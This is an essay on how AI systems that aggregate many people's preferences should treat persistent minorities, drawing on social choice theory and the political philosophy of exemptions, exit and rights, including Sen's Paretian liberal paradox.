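# How AI systems that aggregate human values should treat lasting dissenting minorities

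## Aggregation, lasting minorities and opt-outs

An AI system that serves many people has to act on some view of what they want, and they usually want different things. Developers often deal with this by collecting preferences from a large group, combining them by some rule, and training the system to act on the result. Economists and philosophers call the combining step aggregation, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of aggregation rules. A value-aggregating AI is a system whose developers set its behaviour this way, using many people's preferences or values.

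Whatever rule the developers pick, some people will get an outcome they reject. Most of us put up with that when the losses fall on different people over time. It is harder to defend when the same people lose every time, which raises the questions of whether they should be able to opt out, on what terms, and who should bear the burden.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against the usual assumption that an AI serving several people should satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible. They would prefer many AI systems, each following norms that the people concerned have agreed on for that system's role. But they concede that the techniques now in use typically aggregate preferences, so the question of how to treat people whose preferences lose out already arises.

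### Three examples

The most familiar case is a chatbot trained on pooled ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a single scoring function to all their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this method treats raters as interchangeable and disagreement between them as noise around one right answer. They also show that, given unlimited comparisons, the scores rank answers exactly as a Borda count would. This old voting rule scores an option by how often it beats a randomly drawn rival.

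Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If each answer is scored by how often it beats a random rival, A scores 60 percent. B scores 70 percent, because 40 percent of raters prefer it to A and all of them prefer it to C, so B wins even though most raters put A first. If the developer first reduces each comparison to the majority's verdict, as many do, A wins both its contests and comes first. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but a preprocessing step that few users will have heard of determines whether the forty get their favourite answer or their least favourite.

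Other developers ask the public for rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had 1,002 US adults propose rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals, then trained a model on the rules with the broadest support. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to sensitive prompts. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, and changed some of the Spec's wording. It also admitted that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

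The last example is a hypothetical superintelligence, far more capable than any person or institution, that acts for all of humanity. The best-known proposal for such a system is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that it should do what people would agree on if they knew more and reasoned better. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that CEV too may need a rule for combining people's views. The stakes are much higher than with a chatbot, which people can stop using if they dislike its manners.

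### Losing sometimes and losing always

Take a group of 100 people who make ten yes-or-no decisions by majority vote, and suppose every vote comes out 60 to 40.

If people's opinions on one issue are unrelated to their opinions on the next, each vote produces a new set of forty losers. Each person has a 0.4 probability of losing any one vote and can expect to lose four of the ten. About ninety of the hundred people will lose between two and six times. The chance that a particular person loses all ten is 0.4^10, or roughly 1 in 9,500, so the group is unlikely to include even one such person.

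If instead the same forty people disagree with the same sixty on every issue, each of the forty loses ten times and nobody else loses. The forty are a persistent minority, meaning a group whose members lose most collective decisions because they repeatedly disagree with the same majority.

| | Opinions independent across issues | The same 40 always disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Result of each vote | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
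| Total losses, counting every person and every vote | 400 | 400 |
| Average losses per person | 4 | 4 |
| People who lose all ten | almost certainly none | 40 |

The two groups have the same vote counts and the same average, which is a problem for a developer whose training method optimises an average. A majority also gains a lot of power by being stable. The sixty hold 60 percent of the votes but get their way every time, and they would do just as well with 51 percent. The essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* similarly observes that the people who gain disproportionate influence over one proposed AI design are the members of "a narrow but solid majority".

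There is little evidence on how common the second pattern is when people disagree about AI. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly each proposed rule split their participants, on a scale from 0 (everyone on one side) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25, which means the typical rule had a gap of 75 percentage points between agreement and disagreement. That is encouraging, but the index is calculated separately for each rule, so it doesn't show whether the same people were on the losing side each time. The sample was also limited to Americans who had at least heard of generative AI. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, warns about the opposite mistake, in which a model gives a single moderate answer and so hides that people's judgments fall into several clusters based on incompatible values.

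### Three forms of opt-out

An opt-out is any arrangement that spares a dissenter some or all of a collective outcome.

An exemption is permission not to follow a rule that binds everyone else. A country with conscription grants one when it excuses a pacifist but still drafts others. If an AI system assigned hospital shifts, an exemption might let one nurse decline a procedure she objects to without changing the rota for the rest of the staff.

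Exit means leaving the group or territory where the collective outcome applies. People can exit by emigrating or, far more easily, by switching to another company's chatbot. The value of exit depends on the alternatives, and there are none if every provider adopts the same rule or if one system acts for all of humanity.

A self-regarding veto is a person's power to block the use of other people's preferences about how she is treated. The idea builds on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, an essay on what could go wrong if a superintelligence settled disagreements by simulated negotiation. The essay argues that an AI acting for a group will have preferences about you, but you will have no meaningful influence over which ones it adopts. It proposes giving each individual such influence, and a veto is the strong version of that proposal.

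In the example of the hundred people, one of the ten votes might be on whether the forty must attend a religious ceremony. A self-regarding veto would let any of the forty exclude the others' preferences about her own attendance from the count. She could not use it to block a new road, even if she would hear the traffic, because the others' preference for a road is not about her. Many cases are less clear than these two, and a working veto would need some way to decide which preferences it covers.

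### More influence instead of a way out

Other remedies still bind everyone to the outcome but give the minority more say in it. The best known is proportionality, which gives a group influence across many decisions in line with its share of the population. A group of forty people out of a hundred would get its way on about four votes in ten.

Huang and colleagues instead sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, then scored each proposed rule by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A rule that 95 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other support scores 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so that rule would fail however large the first group was. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, also give minorities a power to block options, and the strength of that power depends on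 how much approval the challenged option has.

This sort of blocking differs from a self-regarding veto, though the two are easy to confuse. When a minority blocks a rule under either scheme, the rule is removed for everybody, including people who wanted it, whereas a person who uses a self-regarding veto changes only how others' wishes about her count.

A still milder approach changes neither the outcome nor who has to live with it, but tries to build what political scientists call "losers' consent", the willingness of a defeated side to accept a result as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to present participants' experiences to one another, and evaluates whether people on the losing side then feel heard and trust the outcome more. Those effects could be worth having, but someone who has lost ten votes out of ten may start to see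 the system as a way to hear complaints without acting on them.

### Outcomes that can differ and outcomes that cannot

Whether people can opt out depends first on whether the outcome is divisible, meaning it can differ from person to person, or shared, meaning it has to be the same for everyone it reaches.

If sixty people want a formal assistant and forty want a chatty one, no vote is needed, because each person can choose their own tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates a small set of hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from a larger set of defaults for things like tone, depth and format, which each user can change. The hard rules mostly prohibit contributing to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) likewise argues that one decision has to cover everybody when it concerns a model's baseline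 safety rules or shared global infrastructure.

Individual opt-outs can't settle a disagreement about how much risk to allow, because people share the risk. If a user wants a chatbot to tell her alone how to make a dangerous pathogen, granting her request would also endanger her neighbours. A user who thinks the company's limits are too loose can choose the strictest settings for her own account, but she would still face any risk that other people's accounts create.

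The kind of outcome also affects which remedy costs less. Suppose six of the ten decisions concern divisible matters and four concern shared ones. Letting the forty opt out wherever they can brings each of them down from ten losses to four, and the group's total falls from 400 to 160, with the majority giving up nothing. Under proportionality the forty lose six votes each and the sixty lose four each, which comes to 480. Proportionality spreads the losses far more evenly, but it does so by moving some of them onto other people, and the total actually goes up. Opt-outs make losses disappear, but only on the divisible decisions. (All of this counts every loss as equally bad, which real losses are not.)

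The arithmetic also assumes that opting out creates no externalities, meaning burdens on people who did not ask for it. Many outcomes that look divisible do create them. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of a recommendation system that a developer builds to keep each user engaged, and that ends up sharply increasing political polarisation. Although each user has a separate feed, the polarisation affects everyone in the country. Personalisation can also harm the dissenters themselves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of protecting minority values without unstable over-personalisation or making the subgroups that get their own models easier to manipulate.

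Some of the hardest cases combine a shared benefit with a divisible burden. An army defends everyone in the territory, so nobody can opt out of being defended, but the state can excuse one person from serving. That person risks becoming a free rider, someone who benefits from a shared effort without contributing to it. States have often required something else in exchange, such as civilian service.

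### The main positions

Opponents of all opt-outs hold that a decision is collective only if it binds everyone alike. Those who defend opt-outs as a right reply that some claims belong to individuals and no majority may outvote them. Gabriel describes such rights as claims that "resist aggregation". A third view allows people to opt out of any decision, as long as doing so does not harm others. Others would keep everyone bound and give persistent minorities more influence instead.

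### Why look at law

States have faced this problem much longer than AI developers have. Legislatures and courts have excused some people from vaccination, military service, medical duties and taxes, refused to excuse others, and published their reasons. There are also figures on what happened after some of these exemptions were granted, but there are none yet for AI systems.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI models are closely analogous to judges, because both apply general language to situations its writers did not foresee, and in both cases the public needs some way to hold a powerful decision-maker to its wishes. The analogy may be of limited use here, since it concerns how rules are interpreted more than who may opt out of them. Two differences in particular limit how far lessons from states apply to AI systems.

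The first is who makes the rules. Citizens of a democracy can vote out a government that refused them an exemption, or take it to court, but companies write the rules for most AI systems. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude puts Anthropic above operators and users, and that a team in San Francisco decided the values of a system used in dozens of countries. A dissenting user has much weaker means of appeal than a dissenting citizen, though she can usually leave much more easily, at least while rival systems exist.

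The other difference is that a law imposes duties on people, and an exemption releases someone from one of them, whereas the rules in an AI constitution are addressed to the model. Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, suggests in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that even the model need not relate to such a document as law, and that it may be better to think of it as a guide to raising the model. Either way, the dissenting user typically has no duty to be excused from. She objects to how the system behaves towards her, so sparing her means getting it to treat her differently. The legal comparison fits better where an AI system itself assigns duties, as the hospital scheduler does when it assigns a nurse to procedures.

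## Philosophical arguments for and against exempting dissenters

Most people think a fair vote binds the losers, but some philosophers think it binds them less when the same people lose every time. If they are right, losing repeatedly could be enough to entitle a minority to some exemption, whatever the merits of the latest decision. Other defenders of exemptions appeal to the dissenter's conscience or to her freedom to leave. Their critics doubt that either can justify exempting some people from a rule that binds everyone else.

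An imaginary case will help compare these arguments. A region of 100,000 people hands its public health service to an AI system, which diagnoses patients, chooses their treatment and decides who gets scarce drugs and beds. The system's developers set its priorities by combining all residents' values. A religious community of 3,000 believes that only humans may make life-and-death decisions. Its members have lost every vote on the health service and nearly every other regional vote. They want human doctors for themselves and their children, and they want the system to hold none of their medical records. They would also prefer not to pay for the system.

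### Christiano on repeated defeat

The philosopher Thomas Christiano develops the claim about repeated defeat in detail, starting from public equality, the principle that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see. A government can meet this standard by giving each person an equal say, but not merely by enacting the policies it thinks best, because people disagree about which policies are just. Someone who then disobeys because she disagrees with the result is claiming a larger say than everyone else, so losers normally ought to comply.

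Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, extends this to persistent minorities in four steps:

1. An equal say protects certain interests. People's judgments about policy are biased, so each person needs a way to correct the biases of others. She also has an interest in feeling at home in her society, and in having others affirm her as an equal.
2. A group that never or almost never gets its way has no effective means of influencing law and policy. Its members' interests suffer much as they would if they had no vote.
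3. Taking away their votes would violate public equality, so leaving them in this position violates it too.
4. The majority's authority comes from public equality. The existence of a persistent minority therefore undercuts that authority.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, which Christiano co-wrote, contrasts "undercutting" with "rebutting". A rebutting consideration competes with the reasons for obeying and may outweigh them, while an undercutting one removes those reasons or severely weakens them. If Christiano is right, the region can still tell the 3,000 how much good the AI service does, but it can't say that they owe obedience to a fair vote. This applies even if the majority sincerely tries to treat the minority well but gets it wrong every time by the minority's standards.

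Critics mostly attack the comparison between having no vote and having a vote that never wins. Su (2019), in *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"*, describes a school of "pure proceduralists" who regard constant losers as unlucky but still equal, since every vote carries the same weight. Su disagrees, and would require public justification so that the minority's voice gets a real hearing. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, observes that a persistent minority can arise by accident from the way people's interests cluster, while its members vote and speak on the same terms as everyone else. Ten also asks why such a minority should have a special claim when migrants or over-punished prisoners may suffer worse. Christiano answers that a democracy keeps its authority despite even a major injustice, unless that injustice amounts to public inequality. This answer is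 consistent, but it relies heavily on the idea of public inequality.

It is also unclear whether individual members of a lasting minority have less power than other voters. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (Abizadeh, 2021) argues that they do, because a voter gains power when many others are disposed to vote her way. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) replies that a member of the majority who changed her mind would not take the rest with her. Similarly, two newspapers may always report the same scandals, but if one kept quiet, the other would still publish. On this view, the majority as a group has more power than the minority, but it is harder to find an inequality between individual voters.

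Ingham and Kolodny's main example is also a good test of Christiano's view. In it, 2,000,001 white voters repeatedly outvote 1,000,000 black voters to approve white supremacist policies. The black voters might complain that their preferences go unmet, that the policies oppress them, or that as a group they have less power than the whites. If a million supremacists instead lost every vote to two million opponents, their preferences would still go unmet and they would still have less power as a group, but they would not be oppressed. Most people would say that the supremacists had almost no complaint.

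This is a problem for Christiano, who defines a persistent minority by how often it loses and not by why. He could reply that the majority could not give the supremacists what they want without violating public equality, so their defeats on that question can't be what wrongs them. But if they also lose every vote on roads and schools, his argument still gives them a claim to more influence over those decisions. His remedies are partial autonomy and strong rights of consultation, and partial autonomy for supremacists would be hard to justify if anyone else lived in their territory. *A Place at the Table, or the Whole Damn Dining Room?* (2018), a blog essay about immigration and the views of a faction of white American voters, rejects guaranteed shares altogether, arguing that if every faction got a fixed percentage of decisions, "we're not one organization or country".

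The 3,000 have a stronger case than the supremacists, because wanting a human doctor oppresses nobody. The argument supports giving them a self-governing local clinic or a formal right to be consulted about the AI's priorities. It would not help a single objector living elsewhere in the region, since a persistent minority has to be a group of significant size. Nor would it help a community that lost on health but won its share of other votes, no matter how much more it cared about health. It also doesn't settle how the children should be treated, since they never had a vote.

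### Barry's dilemma

Suppose the community asks to be excused from the health service instead of asking for more power. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry argued against such requests in general. If the case for a rule is strong enough to justify imposing it, he argued, everyone should follow it, and otherwise the government should repeal it. He thought there was almost never a principled reason to keep a rule and excuse some people from it.

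Barry's best-known example is slaughter. Britain, among other countries, requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them but exempts Jewish and Muslim slaughter. According to Patten (2016), in *Religious Exemptions and Fairness*, Barry found two positions coherent. A society might let each person weigh animal suffering against the wish to eat meat, or it might decide collectively that some methods of killing are too cruel to allow. Barry saw no sense in banning a method as too cruel and then allowing it when the motive is religious. Leontiev explains in *Exemptions without Justice?* that the rule exists to protect animal welfare, which each killing without stunning sets back, whatever the killer's reasons.

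Barry also answered the complaint that uniform rules burden believers more. In his view, a person who can't drive because of a disability lacks the opportunity to drive, but a person whose religion forbids driving has the opportunity, even though using it would burden her spiritually. He treated that burden like an expensive taste, which other people have no duty to subsidize. The philosopher Jonathan Quong, whose reply Leontiev discusses, thinks this view of opportunity is too narrow. If a police force makes everyone work some weekends, a Protestant recruit will find the shifts tiresome, but an observant Jew can't take the job without breaking the Sabbath. She lacks the opportunity her colleagues have to combine a career with a reasonable religious life.

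The dilemma leaves room for some exceptions. A drug law can exempt medical use, because the law's purpose of protecting health supports the exception. A request for an exemption may also show that the rule is badly drafted. Leontiev imagines a law that closes every shop on Sundays to guarantee a weekly day of rest. A shopkeeper who already closes on Saturdays for religious reasons loses two days' trade. If the law let every shop choose its own day, she would get what she needs without getting anything that others lack. Barry also accepted some exemptions out of prudence or generosity, such as the one that lets Sikh building workers go without helmets, but he did not think anyone had a right to them.

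If the region makes adults use the AI only because it is good for them, that is a weak reason to force it on anyone, and the region should make the AI optional for all 100,000 residents. The community's 3,000 members would then get human doctors without needing an exemption. OpenAI does something similar when it makes most of its rules defaults that any user can change. But if the AI needs everyone's medical records to spot an epidemic early, each missing record makes the warning a little less reliable, and Barry would have no reason to leave out the community's records.

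The dilemma is hard to live with because money is limited. The region may be able to afford human doctors for 3,000 people but not for 100,000. Without exemptions, it would have to either force the AI on people who find it abhorrent or pay for human doctors for everyone, which most residents don't much want. Barry ruled out the obvious compromise of exempting only the people who object.

### Patten on fair opportunity

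Patten thinks that compromise can be right in principle. Barry's dilemma works only if the case for a rule is equally strong for everyone, and it may not be, because the same rule can burden some people far more than others. Let P stand for the public benefit of one more person's following the rule, b for the burden on an ordinary person and B for the burden on a believer. Suppose that

b < P < B.

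A rule's benefit can be large enough to justify binding most people but too small to justify binding a believer, in which case there is a good case for both the rule and an exemption. Minnesota, for example, required slow vehicles to carry a red and orange reflective triangle. Most drivers would hardly care, but some Amish objected to it as a worldly display. If the triangle adds only a little to road safety, that may be enough to justify requiring it of a farmer on a tractor but not of the Amish.

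If governments balanced burdens in this way everywhere, anyone with demanding enough desires could shift the burden of satisfying them onto other people. Patten therefore limits balancing with a principle he calls fair opportunity for self-determination, under which each person should have as much opportunity to pursue her own ends as other people's reasonable claims allow. Unreasonable ends, such as oppressing someone, don't count against the other person's claims. When a standard of fair shares already exists, that standard settles the conflict. For example, an applicant who loses a place at medical school in a fair contest can't reclaim it by showing how badly she wanted it. Patten reserves balancing for the remaining conflicts, such as the one between motorists who want to get around and pedestrians who want to be safe.

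An exemption can also be justified when a government restricts people for their own good. Patten discusses a ban on peyote, a drug that some Native Americans take in religious ceremonies. Concern for users' welfare might justify stopping most of them, who would lose little of importance, but not justify stopping a religious ceremony.

On this account, the community's requests need different answers. The region's main reason for making adults see the AI is their own good, and that is probably too weak to override a conviction about life and death. The cost of the service is a matter of fair shares, so the community has to contribute like everyone else. A sensible settlement would give the community the same sum per head that the region spends on other residents, let it hire its own doctors, and have it pay any extra cost. A mother's opportunity to live by her beliefs doesn't include overriding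 her children's own reasonable claims.

B is the weak point. Patten describes the believers' setback as serious "or so they report", and a government often has little evidence beyond their own reports.

### Conscience and integrity

Patten's defence of religious exemptions works only if some commitments matter more than ordinary preferences, which he assumes for the sake of argument. Cécile Laborde argues in *Liberalism's Religion* (2017) that some do, because they are so closely tied to a person's integrity that she can't betray them without remorse, shame or guilt. Laborde would consider an exemption when a rule burdens such a commitment out of proportion to what the rule achieves, or when the rule already suits the majority's way of life, as a working week with Sundays off does. An AI system that pools everyone's values could easily produce rules that favour the majority without anyone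 intending it, and exempting the minority would then offset that advantage.

Seglow, in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* (2019), responds to what he considers the most powerful objection to exemptions, that people are responsible for their convictions and so should bear the burdens that result. On this view, a Christian who won't work on Sundays can look for another job. Seglow replies that we hold people responsible for their convictions because they identify with them. A person who identifies with her convictions and lives up to them has integrity, which other people can also recognise as valuable. Her identification with her convictions therefore gives others some reason to accommodate her, as well as making her responsible for them.

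The last step is open to doubt. People admire integrity partly because it requires sacrifice, and Seglow himself treats the burdens that believers accept as evidence of how much their values matter to them. One can admire a woman for keeping the Sabbath without thinking that her colleagues should cover her shifts. But Seglow claims only that integrity shifts the burden of justification, and he agrees that a Muslim should normally pay for his own pilgrimage to Mecca. This modest version of the argument still helps the 3,000, because the region would need a good reason, such as a high enough cost, to refuse them human doctors.

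Seglow's view can also handle the unjust demands that are a problem for Christiano. He thinks living up to a conviction has value only if the conviction is reasonable, for instance compatible with other people's rights. A hotel worker's belief that same-sex couples deserve lesser standing therefore gets no weight, and there is no need to balance it against the couple's interest in getting a room. If the community wanted the AI to stop treating unbelievers, that demand would also get no weight, however sincere the community was.

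Brian Leiter, in *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2013), asks why religious conscience should get more protection than any other kind. He compares a Sikh boy who wears a ceremonial dagger to school with a boy whose family hands down a knife from father to son. The Sikh boy has a fair chance of winning an exemption and the other boy has almost none, but Leiter finds no moral reason for the difference. Similarly, a retired nurse in the region, an atheist, might think that no one who cannot die should decide who lives. She wants what the community wants, for nearly the same reason, and turning her away because she has no church would be hard to justify.

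Patten, Laborde and Seglow agree with Leiter up to this point, but they respond by extending protection to serious secular commitments. Leiter argues that if every claim of conscience counted, officials would have to judge the sincerity of anyone who objected to anything, which they cannot do reliably. He would therefore refuse exemptions to religious and secular objectors alike whenever an exemption shifts burdens or risks onto other people. Courts have also disagreed about such exemptions. Under Leiter's rule, the 3,000 and the nurse could still have human doctors at their own expense, but they could not stay out of a system for tracking infectious disease.

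### Exemptions as limits on power

Leontiev suggests that philosophers should ask whether a government had the power to bind an objector in the first place, rather than whether it should grant an exemption. The background is John Rawls's principle that a state may coerce its citizens only on terms they could reasonably accept. Philosophers usually apply this test to a law as a whole and assume that a law which passes it may bind everyone. Leontiev asks whether enforcing the law against a particular objector needs further justification.

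Whether to exempt a dissenter depends largely on what the law makes her do. If a majority puts Darwinian evolution into the school curriculum, parents who reject it have to live in a society that teaches it. Forcing their children to attend the lessons would demand much more of them, and a good case for teaching evolution may not justify compulsory attendance. Likewise, the region may be entitled to set up an AI health service but not to make the 3,000 dissenters submit to its diagnoses. In that case, exempting them would not be a favour, because the region would have no right to compel them.

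Dissenters exempted from a project would probably still have to pay for it. Leontiev considers whether objectors might withhold tax from a project they reject, but concedes that a legislature could pass a tax specifically for that project. Some schemes also work only if they cover everyone. Leontiev thinks copyright is like this, and a register of infections might be too. Leontiev acknowledges that the theory is unfinished because it lacks a clear way to tell active participation from merely living with a law's effects. A rule that quarantines everyone entering the country could count as either.

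### Exit and the people who cannot leave

If dissenters can leave, nobody has to decide whose conscience deserves an exemption. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick built the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) on this idea. People differ too much for one society to be best for all of them, so he proposed a framework in which many communities exist side by side. Each may impose rules on its members that a liberal state could not, provided that people join voluntarily and can leave. A community that treats its members badly should lose them to a better one. (Some writers on superintelligence imagine separate AI-run utopias along similar lines.)

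In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas describes a free society as an archipelago of communities, some liberal and some not. He thinks the most important freedom is being able to leave an association whose ways one can no longer accept. He would rather tolerate some bad communities than create an authority strong enough to correct all of them, because that authority may also be wrong. On his view, the 3,000 could withdraw from the AI health service and run their own clinics by their own rules.

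That might suit most but not all of the 3,000. Political philosophers use the term "internal minorities" for people inside a dissenting group, such as its women, children or doubters, whom the group's own rules may harm. An opt-out that protects the group from the majority can leave these people with less protection from the group.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that a formal right to leave often does little for women in such groups. Suppose a nineteen-year-old in the community has found a lump and would like the AI to look at it. She is formally free to leave, but if the community ended her schooling early and married her off young, she may have no income and know nobody outside, and she could lose her family by leaving. She may also want only to get the lump checked, not to leave. Okin added that people who can't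 credibly threaten to leave have less influence over a group's rules, so the members who most need those rules to change often have the least power over them.

Kukathas answers that people are still free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. This has some force for an adult with money and friends elsewhere, but it does not help a six-year-old with diabetes. Nozick saw the difficulty and wrote that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he did not explain who would make sure of it. In *Cultural Toleration* (1997), Kukathas accepted that toleration on his terms might include communities that deny children conventional medical care. That is a good reason to reject the freedom to leave as the only protection.

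The region could let the community leave on the condition that any member, including an older child, can consult the AI without the elders' permission, and that an outside doctor sees the younger children regularly. Schooling would also matter because it affects whether a child could later live anywhere else, a question the US Supreme Court faced in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

How far the parents' authority extends also depends on how good the AI is. If human doctors do about as well, choosing them for a child is like choosing one hospital over another. If the AI reliably catches childhood cancers that human doctors miss, refusing it starts to look like refusing a blood transfusion. The community's claim over its children could therefore weaken as the technology improves, even if its beliefs don't change.

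### Which arguments depend on a state

If a company runs the health service and the law doesn't require anyone to use it, Leontiev's argument mostly doesn't apply, because it is about the limits of political power and the company has none. Leiter's objection is also weaker, because a state owes religious and secular citizens equal treatment in a way that a Catholic hospital, for example, may not. But a company that exempted only churchgoers would still owe its other customers an explanation.

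Barry's dilemma and Patten's reply concern laws, but they apply almost unchanged to any organisation that imposes a general rule. The organisation should have reasons for the rule, and its members can ask whether those reasons are equally good for everyone. Seglow explicitly extends his own argument to workplaces, universities and clubs, whose rules can help or frustrate people's aims without the force of law.

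Christiano's case for majority rule depends on how much people have at stake together. He defends it as the fair way to run a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's basic interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's, though he allows that it may be fair in other settings too. A chatbot's users do not share such a world. People who depend on a region's only health service come closer to sharing one, and a superintelligence that acted for all of humanity would create one if anything could. The complaint about repeated defeat therefore gets stronger as an AI system controls more of people's lives, whether or not a government runs it.

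Exit, by contrast, is worth less as a system gains control and alternatives disappear. People may also need a state to be able to leave, even if they don't need one to stay. Nozick's framework includes a central authority that enforces each person's right to leave her community. Without something like it, the nineteen-year-old would need the elders' consent to see the AI.

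## Formal results on rights, repeated losses and strategic claims

Even if dissenters have a right to opt out, that right can conflict with the Pareto principle, which seems just as reasonable. This principle says that if every member of a group prefers one outcome to another, the group should not end up with the one they all like less. Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of collective decision can always respect both this principle and even a very small amount of personal freedom.

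### Sen's theorem

Sen had modest freedoms in mind. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would like your walls to be white. The theorem concerns any rule that turns people's rankings of the options into a group verdict on each pair of options, and it sets three conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works whatever preferences people happen to have.
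- **Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people each have one pair of options that is their own business, so that their own preference decides which of the two beats the other.

Sen showed that any rule meeting all three will sometimes leave the group with no best option, because every option loses to some other.

His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it (a), Lewd reads it (b), or nobody does (c). Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to be made to read it, and would least like nobody to read it, because he thinks that would be a waste.

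| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | c: nobody reads | a: Prude reads | b: Lewd reads |
| Lewd | a: Prude reads | b: Lewd reads | c: nobody reads |

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. The choice between a and c is only about whether Prude reads, so it is his to make. He prefers c, so c beats a.
2. The choice between b and c is only about whether Lewd reads. He prefers b, so b beats c.
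3. Both men prefer a to b, so a beats b.

So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Whatever the group picks, it either overrides one man's decision about his own reading or rejects an available option that both men prefer.

Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's paper, proves the result in general, not just for this odd pair. Let Ann control the choice between x and y, and let Ben control the choice between z and w. The rule has to work for any preferences, so we can pick ones that cause a conflict. If Ann and Ben control the same pair, let them disagree about it, and their rights contradict each other. If their pairs share one option, we can copy the book example. If all four options are different, let Ann rank them w, x, y, z from best to worst and let Ben rank them y, z, w, x. Ann's right makes x beat y, and Ben's makes z beat w. Both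 prefer y to z and w to x, so y beats z and w beats x, which completes another cycle. Any other members of the group can share Ann's ranking without changing the result.

### What this means for an AI that grants opt-outs

In the imaginary region, a community of 3,000 rejects the AI health service. Ruth belongs to the community, and her brother Karl has left it. Ruth wants a human doctor, but she cares even more that Karl should have one, because she thinks he is doing something gravely wrong by using the AI. Karl wants to use the AI himself, but he cares even more that Ruth should use it, because he is worried about her health.

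If the region lets each of them choose, Ruth sees a human doctor and Karl uses the AI. Yet both would prefer that Ruth use the AI and Karl see the human doctor. A system built to satisfy preferences as far as possible could therefore assign each of them the option they had refused. This would follow their unanimous preference, but most people would still say that the system had ignored two opt-outs.

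A self-regarding veto prevents this by removing other people's wishes about you from the count. In the book example, Lewd would block Prude's wish that Lewd not read it, and Prude would block Lewd's wish that Prude read it. Prude's wish not to read and Lewd's wish to read remain, so Lewd gets the book and the cycle disappears. The drawback is that the system knowingly chooses this outcome even though both men, all things considered, would prefer that Prude read the book.

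Even if blocking meddling wishes loses nothing, it is hard to say which wishes are meddling. Geist points out that Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading the book, which is not mere nosiness. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford online textbook, calls any preference about what others receive "nosy", including not wanting other people to see bomb-making instructions. A veto that blocked every nosy preference would block that one too. A workable veto has to let through concerns about harm to third parties, and somebody has to decide which concerns are really about harm.

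The opposite approach is to protect a choice only when it doesn't affect anyone else's welfare, which is roughly what two of Sen's early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, proposed. Sen (1971) replied that such a liberalism would contain "nothing on minority rights, nothing on the right to privacy", since it would defend a person's freedom only when nobody else minded. This is a serious problem for a lasting minority, because the majority often minds its choices a great deal.

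Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to chatbots trained on human ratings and concludes that no such system can respect every user's private preferences. Mishra recommends building many models, each aligned with a particular group. The conclusion is too strong, because Sen showed that every rule fails for some possible preferences, not that it fails for the preferences people actually have. Mishra's example, about three statements a model might make on a political party, doesn't produce a cycle, because one of the statements respects both raters' rights and no other statement is better for both. A statement shown to everyone is also probably not anybody's private business. Separate models may still be a good idea, but the theorem would still apply to them. They would give Ruth and Karl the doctors they chose, which settles the conflict in favour of rights.

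### Gibbard's reply

The philosopher Allan Gibbard answered Sen in 1974 by treating personal rights as ones their holders can waive. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls such rights "alienable". If both men insist on their rights, Lewd reads the book, which is Prude's worst outcome. If Prude waives his right not to read it, c no longer beats a. Then a beats b because both men prefer it, b beats c because Lewd has the right to decide between them, and Prude reads the book. Prude has good reason to waive his right because this is his second-best outcome.

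This works well for Prude because he can improve his position alone, but Ruth can't. If she agrees to use the AI and Karl makes no concession, both of them use it, which is the worst outcome for her. They need a bargain, but each would be tempted to break it. Once Ruth has used the AI, for example, Karl would rather use it too. Someone would have to enforce an agreement about who their doctors are, and many people who like opt-outs would dislike that.

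Under Gibbard's formal rule, everyone's preferences determine whether a person has waived a right. An AI system using this rule might correctly calculate that a dissenter would gain by giving up her exemption. But if it then treated her as having given it up, she would have an exemption only when the system agreed with her about using it. Gibbard's reply is more attractive if the system has to ask her first.

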